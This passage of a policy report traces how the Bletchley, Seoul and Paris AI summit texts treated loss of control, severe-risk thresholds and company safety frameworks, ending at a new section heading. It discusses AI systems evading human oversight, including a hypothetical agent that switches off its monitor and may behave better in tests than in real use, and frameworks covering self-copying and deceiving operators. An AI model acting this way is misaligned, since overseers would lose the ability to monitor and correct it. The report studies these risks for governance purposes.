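The Bletchley Declaration left it unclear whether its sentence about catastrophic harm applied to problems of control. The Seoul Ministerial Statement explicitly counts these problems among severe risks. Its paragraph 1.4 uses the phrase "such severe risks" to put a system that evades oversight on the same level as one that helps someone make chemical weapons.

This equality does not extend to governments' legal obligations. On weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. They had no treaty to cite on AI systems that evade oversight, and a government that ignored paragraph 1.4 would not be breaking any law.

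The ministers also dropped "catastrophic" and did not define "severe", so a severe risk could fall well short of a catastrophe. This looser wording may have been part of the appeal for a sceptical government.

The sentence on loss of control contains two hedges. Severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability or propensity, so the ministers did not claim that any model had this ability, or that it would certainly be dangerous if it did. The sentence about weapons has the same two hedges, which suggests that they reflect the caution of the whole document and not any special doubt about loss of control. But the ministers called for more data on agentic systems and made no such call in paragraph 1.3, on weapons. They therefore treated the evidence on agentic systems as less settled, which was a fair description of the research in May 2024.

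### Who joined the ministers' statement

Twenty-five of the 28 original Bletchley countries joined the ministers' statement, as did the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland did not. Mexico and New Zealand also joined, though neither was an original Bletchley country. New Zealand accepted the Seoul ministers' language in May 2024 and, according to the UK government, joined the milder Bletchley Declaration only on 23 October.

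India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia all accepted paragraph 1.4, so support for it extended beyond the countries with large AI companies and their closest allies. The United States and France also accepted it. France and India would host the next two summits and could have reused the paragraph as agreed language.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), an account of the ministers' day by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, helps in judging the three absences. It lists 19 governments as the main participants. Brazil and Ireland are not among them, but neither are nine countries that did sign, including Italy, Mexico and the Netherlands. Governments could evidently join without sending a minister to Seoul, so Brazil and Ireland may have declined, or their officials may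 not have got around to signing. Ireland was at least represented through the EU.

China is the only government on the Japanese list that did not join the statement.

### Why China did not sign

China did not sign the ministers' statement, although some accounts report that it did. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* states that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". But China is on none of the official lists for the ministers' statement, and Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported on the day that China had taken part in the talks but not signed.

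Neither Landi nor the British government gave a reason. In a note to its press release, the UK government said that China had attended in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", and that it hoped China would continue to do so. China did not join the leaders' Declaration either. Ritchie and colleagues write only that China "refrained from signing" it and did not rule out taking part in future.

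China's own statements in 2024 suggest that it shared the concern about loss of control. As Concordia AI recounts, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January that human control over AI was a red line. In September a Chinese standards committee published a framework that discussed loss of control among the risks of frontier AI. China could still have objected to the Seoul wording on the subject, but there is no public sign that it did.

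The way the summit was organised more plausibly explains why China did not sign. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as Britain had at Bletchley Park. The ministers' statement opens by "building upon" the three priorities that the leaders had discussed the day before, so China would have had to endorse work from a meeting to which it was not invited. The ministers also gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation, and China had no national institute at the time. Concordia AI's review adds that Chinese diplomats were promoting governance centred on the United Nations, where China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March and won adoption of its own in July.

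Any of these reasons would have been enough, but all are inferred from circumstances. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is suitably cautious, taking China's absence to suggest "some limitations" to the consensus at Bletchley. But it also notes that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the companies' safety commitments in Seoul.

Without the drafts, there is also no way to tell whether China's absence made the stronger wording possible. Britain and its partners might have had to soften paragraph 1.4 to get China to sign, or China might have refused to sign over something else.

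### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The leaders agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" and that international discussions of AI should include all three. The ministers then used the three goals as the headings of their statement. The innovation section covered giving small companies and universities access to AI resources, protecting intellectual property and retraining workers. The inclusivity section covered sharing the benefits of AI fairly, closing digital divides and helping developing countries build and use AI.

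The Bletchley Declaration had already called for "pro-innovation" governance and inclusive international cooperation, but only as qualifications in a text about safety, issued at the AI Safety Summit. In Seoul, innovation and inclusivity became goals equal in rank to safety, and the summit's name no longer included the word "safety".

South Korea was behind the change. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the summit by promising to "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity", CSIS reports. According to Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yeol presented the combination of the three goals as South Korea's contribution to harmonising the world's many AI initiatives. South Korea also had an industrial interest. Yoon wanted the country to become the world's third AI power after the United States and China, according to the Asia Pacific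 Foundation of Canada, and the ministers' statement encourages the use of low-power AI chips, a Korean priority.

The two hosts publicised rather different achievements. The British press release led with severe risks. Asia Business Daily put chips in its headline and summarised the ministers' statement in four points, none of them about AI systems that evade oversight. Both accounts were accurate, as the statement was broad enough for each host to emphasise the part it had wanted.

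Critics complained that this breadth had diluted what made the first summit unique. CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint and noted that attendance and press coverage were down, but it still judged the summit a success, mainly because more countries were founding safety institutes and had agreed to link them. Others welcomed the wider agenda. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the main positive of Seoul was its attention to known harms, after what Cantwell-Corn considered too much speculation at Bletchley. Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, wanted summits to discuss both speculative and present harms, and praised them as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda.

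The ministers' text shows little sign that the wider agenda diluted safety. Safety comes first and takes up six of the 13 numbered paragraphs under the three headings, and paragraph 1.4 is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration except on the scale of the possible harm. The wider agenda may even have helped, because a government with no frontier developers had more reason to sign a statement that also promised it help with education and technology, though no signatory is on record as having signed for that reason. Velasco and colleagues cite Seoul as a precedent for an agenda of advanced AI "plus opportunities", which they distinguish from the French approach of adding topics that have little to do with the most advanced systems.

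The leaders' Declaration is better evidence for the critics. It contains all three goals and a good deal about safety, but nothing in it indicates that people might lose control of AI. The ministers' statement therefore had the strongest loss-of-control language of the summits, but the leaders had already endorsed safety without any such language. A later host could follow the leaders' example and still claim to be continuing the work of Seoul. By then, French officials were telling CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris.

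## The plan to define severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit

In Seoul, the ministers set themselves a deadline of the Paris summit, less than nine months away, for proposals on when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe. They had just listed systems that evade human oversight among the severe risks, so the task covered loss of control as well as weapons. This is the only place in the summit texts where governments tied loss of control to a specific task and deadline.

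### What the ministers planned

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, the ministers "acknowledge our role" in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". In paragraph W3, they plan to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify these thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

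The ministers set a firm date but stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so officials could try and fail without breaching the text. The proposals would be "for consideration", but the ministers did not say who would consider them or which body would develop them.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* made the plan sound firmer. It reported that countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds", which could cover AI's ability to evade human oversight. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the level at which risks become severe. These levels can differ because people may tolerate a severe risk if it is managed, as they do with a dam above a town that engineers inspect.

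### What a threshold for evading oversight would need

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. A monitoring program records the agent's commands and alerts an engineer to unusual ones. To define when such an agent poses a severe risk, governments would have to decide what to measure, what level is too high and which safeguards to assume.

To measure capability, evaluators could tell the agent to switch off the monitor without setting off an alert, and count how often it succeeds. To measure propensity, they could give it 1,000 ordinary tasks that would go faster with the monitor off, and count how often it tries to switch the monitor off without being told to. The ministers' phrase "capability or propensity" leaves open whether a bad result on one test would be enough. An agent that always succeeds may be more dangerous than one that always fails, even if it tries far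 less often.

Suppose governments set the level at one uninstructed attempt per 1,000 tasks. An office that gives the agent 20 tasks a day would see one attempt every 50 days. If the agent does a million tasks a day across all its customers, there would be 1,000 attempts a day. The ministers had allowed for this difference in scale by listing a model's "reach" among the possible criteria.

Such a low rate is also hard to test for. An agent that averages one attempt per 1,000 tasks would have about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without making any. Evaluators would need about 3,000 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%, and the result would mean little if the agent behaved better in tests than in real use.

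The phrase "without appropriate mitigations" is the hardest to apply. For weapons, evaluators can apply it fairly simply by removing a model's filters and asking it for help with a pathogen. But when they test whether an agent evades oversight, the monitor is itself a safeguard, and without it the agent has nothing to evade. Governments would have to choose a standard amount of oversight, such as one monitoring program and no engineer approving commands, and measure evasion against that.

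Google DeepMind later did roughly this, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the company's first level when it is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". It reaches the second when the company cannot rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control even if its outputs are monitored. Google DeepMind calls both levels illustrative and does not quantify either.

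### The companies' promise

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

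Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. It had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds.

The companies' commitments were much firmer than the ministers' plan. The companies used the word "commit", and on the day of the summit anyone could check whether a framework existed. They left themselves some room to change their approaches, which "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes in public.

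The companies did not mention loss of control. The word "control" appears only in "security controls", which protect unreleased model weights, and the text does not mention human oversight, deception or misalignment. The companies also did not define "severe", so a company could keep its promise with a framework that covered only weapons and hacking.

The governments' thresholds could have filled this gap. The companies were to set their own thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they would have found it hard to ignore a shared definition of severe risk that included evading oversight. But the governments also planned to consult the companies, and neither text specified which side would set its thresholds first.

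### What governments did before Paris

The OECD began with its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which asked, among other things, what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold. In November 2024, researchers presented early results from 45 replies and a separate survey of 166 experts (summarised in OECD, 2025). Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them, but disagreed about what should happen when a model crossed one. The researchers also reported a lack of reliable methods for estimating the risks.

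Some people at the presentation questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. They thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises steeply beyond some point, as with speed limits for vehicles, but might not suit other risks.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the leaders at Seoul had hoped to form, first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. It had ten members, nine countries and the EU, and was chaired by the United States. In a fact sheet on the meeting, NIST (2024), the US standards agency, listed the priorities as AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. The largest sum announced in the fact sheet, more than $11 million, was for research on AI-generated content.

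The network's first joint test measured a Meta model's general knowledge, tendency to make things up and performance in several languages. According to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute, the second used ten languages and included cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither test measured whether a model would evade oversight.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to the ministers' plan in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The institutes agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, such as being transparent and reproducible. They mentioned thresholds only as an example of the criteria an assessor might use, and did not propose any or mention loss of control.

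The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, then held a conference nearby for about 100 people from companies and research organisations. The call for submissions, AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), invited them to discuss "Who should set thresholds and why?" Six months earlier, 27 countries had supposedly answered part of that question.

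Three days before the summit, the British institute and the OECD held a two-hour session in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to the ministers' "ambition" and lists a first panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?" According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants doubted that anyone could set a numerical limit for frontier AI like those used in aviation. US aviation regulators can require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, but frontier AI changes constantly and has little history of accidents. Other participants replied that nuclear power had also been new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

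The participants also warned against applying the same standard to every risk, because cybercrime is well established while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. They did not settle what anyone should do if a model crossed a threshold.

Governments had therefore done some of the planned collaboration, but there is no public sign of a joint proposal. The difficulty was partly technical. Six months after the summit, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the final paper on the OECD survey, still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. That does not fully excuse the governments, because several companies had published rough thresholds despite the same uncertainty.

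### What the companies published

A month after the summit, METR counted 12 published frameworks. By then, four more companies had joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20. Based on the companies named in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 published a framework, as did two of the later four, Magic and NVIDIA. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing that qualified.

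The companies had promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, judged that most of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word.

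### What the Paris programme did with this work

The summit programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the London defence think tank RUSI. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city.

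All three writers wanted governments to cooperate more on AI safety, and they were describing the main programme. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds that one preparatory track, "Trust in AI", covered both the commitments and the institutes' network, which held its second meeting at the summit. The Palaiseau session was also an official side event. The work therefore continued outside the main programme, while in the main statement, which the Élysée published, participants only "note" the companies' commitments.

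### Where the thresholds stand in 2026

No group of governments has publicly agreed on a severe-risk threshold for evading oversight, or for any of the other risks the ministers named. The EU has come nearest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess but, as METR notes, leaves each developer to define its own risk levels. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their own thresholds. It sets the bar for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, but these figures measure the harm done, and an evaluator could not use them to determine when a model had become dangerous.

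At least five of the 20 companies have a framework that treats loss of control, or a direct cause of it, as a risk to manage. METR's comparison of December 2025 shows four, and by July 2026 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Meta with loss-of-control provisions as well. OpenAI and Microsoft are borderline cases:

| Company | What its framework covers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment, with two illustrative levels for undermining human control |
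| Magic | A model that, when told to, could keep itself running and copy itself using the proceeds of cybercrime |
| Naver | "Loss of control", alongside misuse |
| xAI | "Loss of control", with a limit on how often a model lies in one test |
| Meta | Loss-of-control provisions, added since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Self-copying and undermining safeguards, as subjects for research without thresholds |
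| Microsoft | "Advanced autonomy", measured by the work a model can do alone |

Only xAI's entry has a number comparable to the one in the hypothetical example. The company would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The benchmark does not show whether a model would switch off a monitor.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. These changes may not breach the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, but a threshold is of little use if a company can cross it whenever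 a rival does.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. According to the institute, the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause.

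## The Paris statement of February 2025 and its drafts

The statement governments issued in Paris on 11 February 2025 contains no loss-of-control language. The word "control" does not appear in its six paragraphs, and "risks" appears once, in a sentence about information integrity. Nothing suggests that such language was deleted at the last minute. French officials had already left loss of control out of a list of AI's risks in November 2024, and a draft that leaked in the week before the summit is almost identical to the text the Élysée published.

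### France's note of November 2024

On 26 November 2024, eleven weeks before the summit, France explained its plans to EU ministers in a three-page note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024). The ministers were due to hear about the summit under "any other business" at a meeting on transport, telecommunications and energy.

French officials gave six examples of AI's "legitimate risks and concerns": misinformation, discrimination caused by bias, citizens' rights, malicious use, too little transparency and a wider digital divide. The list mentioned malicious use only briefly and left out loss of control, though Britain had organised the Bletchley Park summit around these two risks. Six months earlier, France had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, which included a paragraph on AI systems that evade human oversight.

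A list of examples in a short briefing may be incomplete, but the rest of the note supports the same conclusion. The summit would have five topics: public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Work on the safety of advanced AI belonged under trust. The officials gave some smaller examples of what the summit might deliver, such as open-source tools against cyberattacks and disinformation, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. They then suggested three main results, none of them about trust: a platform to help countries build AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer global governance.

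The note also contains the phrase "align AI with public interest". At Bletchley Park, alignment had meant that an AI system does what people intend, whereas France was concerned with what people use AI for. A landlord's pricing system that raises rents exactly as instructed is aligned with its owner's intent, but many tenants would deny that it serves the public interest.

France wrote this eight weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Nothing in the note suggests that French officials were anticipating a new American position, though they could have been, since Trump had already won the election.

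### The drafts and who has seen them

President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, ran the preparations with five thematic envoys, who had been collecting proposals from governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups since June. Few of the resulting drafts are public:

| Date | Text | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 December 2024 | Draft closing statement | No, known from a press report |
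| Undated, probably before 30 January | Draft with "clear monitoring" of the voluntary commitments | No, the press quoted one sentence |
| 14 and 21 January 2025 | Drafts for the EU's working party | No |
| 30 January | Draft statement | Yes, leaked in full |
| 31 January | Draft for the working party's last meeting | No, but it may be the leaked draft |
| 4 February, reissued 7 February | Version for the EU's approval | Yes, in the reissued copy |
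| 11 February | Published statement | Yes |

The December draft is known from *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Governments hoped to agree on a system of AI governance, with a new global forum that would receive contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes. The network had held its first meeting three weeks earlier. The forum would have given the institutes a regular way to bring their findings to governments, including any about systems that evade oversight.

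Two days after the summit, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quoted another sentence that had disappeared: "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments". It came from "an early draft", which may or may not be the December one. The final text replaced it with "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" and also dropped the mention of the institutes' network.

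The change from "committed" to "note" replaces the strongest diplomatic verb with the weakest. It also drops the undertaking to monitor progress, since participants who only note promises have no reason to check whether they were kept. Several of the companies had not produced the safety frameworks they promised for Paris, and under the draft wording governments would have had to say so or explain why they had not checked. The draft sentence was still weak, because it gave no date and did not say who would do the monitoring.

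The drafts also became weaker on subjects other than safety. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the latest drafts had scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance, and had given the UN more prominence and the OECD less. This pattern is consistent with a host cutting firm promises of every kind to keep the support of as many governments as possible, though someone may also have objected to the safety passages in particular.

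None of the sentences journalists have quoted from the early drafts concerns loss of control. The December draft and the "clear monitoring" sentence show that France was at one stage willing to give safety institutions and company promises a larger role, but not that anyone proposed repeating what the earlier summits had agreed about loss of control.

### The leaked draft and the published text

Several sources gave the draft of 30 January to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, which printed it in *Leaked*. The draft's six paragraphs match those of the statement published eleven days later, except that "XX countries" became "over 100 countries". Both versions contain the same language mistakes. The participants "take notes of" discussions elsewhere and want to study AI's effect on jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories".

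The two texts can therefore be called identical in their main wording. The published version has three footnotes that are not in the leaked draft as Transformer printed it. According to the Élysée, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, nine countries founded the new public-interest platform, and the reference to "multistakeholder dialogues" follows the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process.

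The copy of the Élysée statement that the EU's Council secretariat circulated on 7 February differs from both the leaked draft and the published text. Instead of the sentence about taking notes, it has "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This refers to a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described its work in their own names in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

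The EU's governments appear to have approved a sentence on mapping that is not in the published statement. The sentence may have been added after 30 January and removed after the EU voted, or the European Commission may have been working from a parallel draft. The sentence has nothing to do with loss of control, but the discrepancy shows that the text was not quite as fixed as the words "final version" in the EU's paperwork suggest.

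The Council of the EU recorded that this final version reflected comments from the member states. If so, most of the resulting changes had been made by 30 January. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a public register, confirms that the working party had a draft for its video conference on 31 January. Another entry lists Austria's comments on the Élysée statement. The register doesn't include the text of either document, so it doesn't show whether Austria asked for anything about safety. The Council also classed its own versions of 4 and 7 February as restricted.

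In the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials asked the member states on 5 February to answer "YES or NO" by noon the next day, though they later extended the deadline twice. According to the Council, only Italy attached a statement, which said there were too few details about the public-interest platform for Italy to decide whether to join. No government complained on record that the statement lacked the language of Bletchley or Seoul. In 2023, the EU had wanted the summit's approach to include a focus on loss of control.

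### What the participants wrote about safety

The Paris statement agreed by participants in the AI Action Summit (2025) contains the word "safety" four times. One use is the first item in a list of questions for "global reflection", ahead of sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. The other three are in the fifth paragraph, including one in the name of the Bletchley Park summit. The agreed phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears twice.

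In the first sentence of the fifth paragraph, the participants wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". This makes safety a condition for economic and social gains, but doesn't specify what people should be kept safe from. The capital letters add to the uncertainty. At technology companies, a "trust and safety" team deals with fraud, abuse and illegal content, and Transformer, citing Politico, reported that a leaked slide deck about a foundation planned for the summit included "trust and safety tooling". But Trust was also the name of the summit track that covered advanced AI. The wording could therefore satisfy both a government worried about deepfakes and one worried about systems that deceive their operators.

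In the second sentence, the participants "commend the role" of the earlier summits, which they call "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety, and then note the voluntary commitments. The French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is a translation from the English and is slightly less approving. For "commend" it uses *soulignons*, which means "highlight" or "underline" and need not imply praise.

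Only the third sentence is about the future: "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Information integrity is roughly whether people can rely on what they read, see and hear. A fake recording of a candidate released the night before an election would damage it. In 2023, the countries at Bletchley Park had been especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Of these, only disinformation has an equivalent in the Paris statement. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to information integrity but complained that it came with no concrete measures.

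In the same sentence, the participants promised to "continue the work on AI transparency". The countries at Bletchley Park had wanted transparency about developers' plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. The Paris wording is broader and would cover even a label on a computer-generated picture.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the Paris statement "builds on the work" of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which overstates the connection. The participants praised the earlier summits and repeated the concern about disinformation, but they took up none of the tasks on frontier AI that the earlier texts had set.

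### The missing language

Most of what the earlier summits had accepted about advanced AI has no counterpart in Paris:

| Subject | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced systems | "frontier AI" | no separate mention |
| Losing control | "unintended issues of control"; "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | none |
| Alignment | "alignment with human intent"; "misalignment" | "align on-going governance efforts"; actions "aligned with a sustainable and inclusive AI" |
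| Human oversight | "appropriate" and "meaningful" human oversight | none, though AI should be "human-centric" |
| Gravity of the harm | "catastrophic"; "severe risks" | none |
| Severe-risk thresholds | proposals due before the Paris summit | none |
| AI safety institutes | a "unique role" in international cooperation | none |

Dropping the term "frontier AI" probably did the most damage to the language on control, because the earlier sentences about control were all about frontier systems. The Paris statement treats AI as one thing. It mentions models chiefly to say that solutions should focus on "open AI models", subject to national rules. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall the copies if the model later turns out to be dangerous, so a remark about control would have fit naturally here, but the statement does not include one.

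The omission of human oversight is more surprising. Governments had used the phrase for years in its routine sense, and supporting it does not require a belief in AI systems that resist their operators. Reluctance to discuss such systems therefore cannot fully explain the omission. The statement lists many qualities that AI should have, from "ethical" to "inclusive", but contains very little about how people should supervise it.

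France also had wording available that China had already accepted. China had not joined the Seoul texts, but China, India and France had all joined the Bletchley Declaration, which included the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". France could have reused that phrase in the Paris statement, though a government that accepted it in 2023 might still have objected to repeating it. There is no public evidence that France tried to include it.

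The participants also left out the International AI Safety Report, which had come out less than two weeks before the summit and reviewed the evidence on loss of control. Instead, they "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both promised in an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. A scientific panel could study loss of control, but the participants did not ask for this. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI, records that UN members agreed in 2025 to establish the panel.

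### What filled the statement instead

The participants affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without too much concentration in the market
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability, "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance.

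The statement then describes three initiatives. The largest is a platform and "incubator" for public-interest AI, founded by Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It would support projects in areas including data, computing power, model development, auditing and training. The statement devotes more words to this platform than to its paragraph on trust and safety.

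The second subject was AI's use of energy. The participants said this was the first time a summit had discussed it in a "multi-stakeholder format", and they welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April and gather data on AI's electricity needs worldwide. The third subject was jobs, for which the participants wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects workplaces, training and education.

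An observatory collects data, and governments can ignore its findings. But the energy work had a subject, a responsible organisation and an opening date, though the date was not in the statement itself. No organisation had been responsible for working out the thresholds for severe risk, and the Paris summit also dropped them from its agenda.

The wider agenda does not by itself explain the omission. The ministers in Seoul also covered innovation, inclusivity, workers' skills and energy-efficient chips, and they still included a paragraph on AI evading oversight. In Paris a single clause would have been enough. The participants listed four coming events at which they would "follow up on our commitments", namely a summit in Kigali, an ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit, but they gave none of these a task concerning frontier AI.

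### "Human control" in the declaration on weapons

Governments did use the words "human control" in Paris, but in a separate declaration about a different problem, AI-enabled weapons. France promoted this Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems because the main statement covered only civil AI. According to France's later submission to the UN, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, the declaration's central commitment was that signatories would not authorise a life-or-death decision by an autonomous weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

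According to Bruun and colleagues, an autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Human control over such a weapon concerns who decides to use force and who answers for it. France wants commanders to be able to check what an AI system proposes and reject it if necessary, and to face legal responsibility for serious violations of the laws of war. The European Union likewise insists in its *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) that people make the decisions on the use of force and remain accountable for them.

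Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank it finds. The drone does what its designers and commanders intended, and they can call it back at any time, so nobody has lost control of it in the sense of the Bletchley or Seoul texts. Yet no person chose the tank it destroyed, and that worries people who want human control of weapons. Conversely, if a civilian AI agent copied itself to servers around the world and deceived the people trying to remove it, that could be a loss of control, but the declaration on weapons would not apply.

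The two concerns sometimes overlap. An armed system that people could no longer recall would raise both. France also warns that dependence on military AI could lead people to stop taking responsibility for decisions, which resembles passive loss of control.

The commitment, as France describes it, is easy to meet because it covers only weapons that operate *completely* outside human control. An army could argue that one officer watching a screen is enough control. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, most states now accept that the right amount of human control depends on the circumstances, according to Bruun and colleagues. States still disagree on whether international law already requires that control.

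Fewer than half as many countries joined the declaration on weapons as signed the main statement. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a news report on the summit, says 26 countries joined the weapons declaration. The European Union counted 27 on 26 February, and France later counted 28, so a few governments probably joined late.

### How many signed the main statement

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the main statement, for a total of 60 signatories. The count is the same in the AI Action Summit text on the Canadian prime minister's website and in the French version. All 27 EU members are among the 58 countries.

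Other totals range from 60 "states" to 73 signatories. One reason is that governments were still deciding whether to sign. Reuters reported that, according to the Élysée, more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Another reason is the Élysée's English release of 11 February, which numbers its entries up to 73. Besides its mistakes over Estonia and Cambodia, the release lists 15 organisations after the countries, including UNESCO, a French university and a consumer group.

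The numbers in between are harder to trace, but most are what a reader would get by counting differently:

- **60 states.** HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from a Dutch think tank, has the right total but treats the EU and the African Union Commission as states.
- **61 countries and regional blocs.** CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* has one too many. Adding Cambodia to the Élysée's list without removing the second Estonia would produce this number.
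- **62 signatories.** Reporters Without Borders may have stopped at the African Union Commission, which is number 62 on the Élysée's list, after the UN and UNESCO.
- **63 signatories.** Climate Action counts 61 countries and then adds the EU and the African Union Commission, which a total of 61 probably included already.
- **64 signatories.** HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* matches number 64 on the list, the Council of Europe.

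Most of the countries that had previously accepted loss-of-control language also signed the Paris statement, which omitted it. Of the 28 countries that first joined the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris, as did 21 of the 27 that had joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. These governments could sign without changing their minds about the hazard, and none is known to have made restoring it to the text a condition of signing. The same six countries from both groups did not sign: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

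## The American and British refusals and the argument over the Paris text

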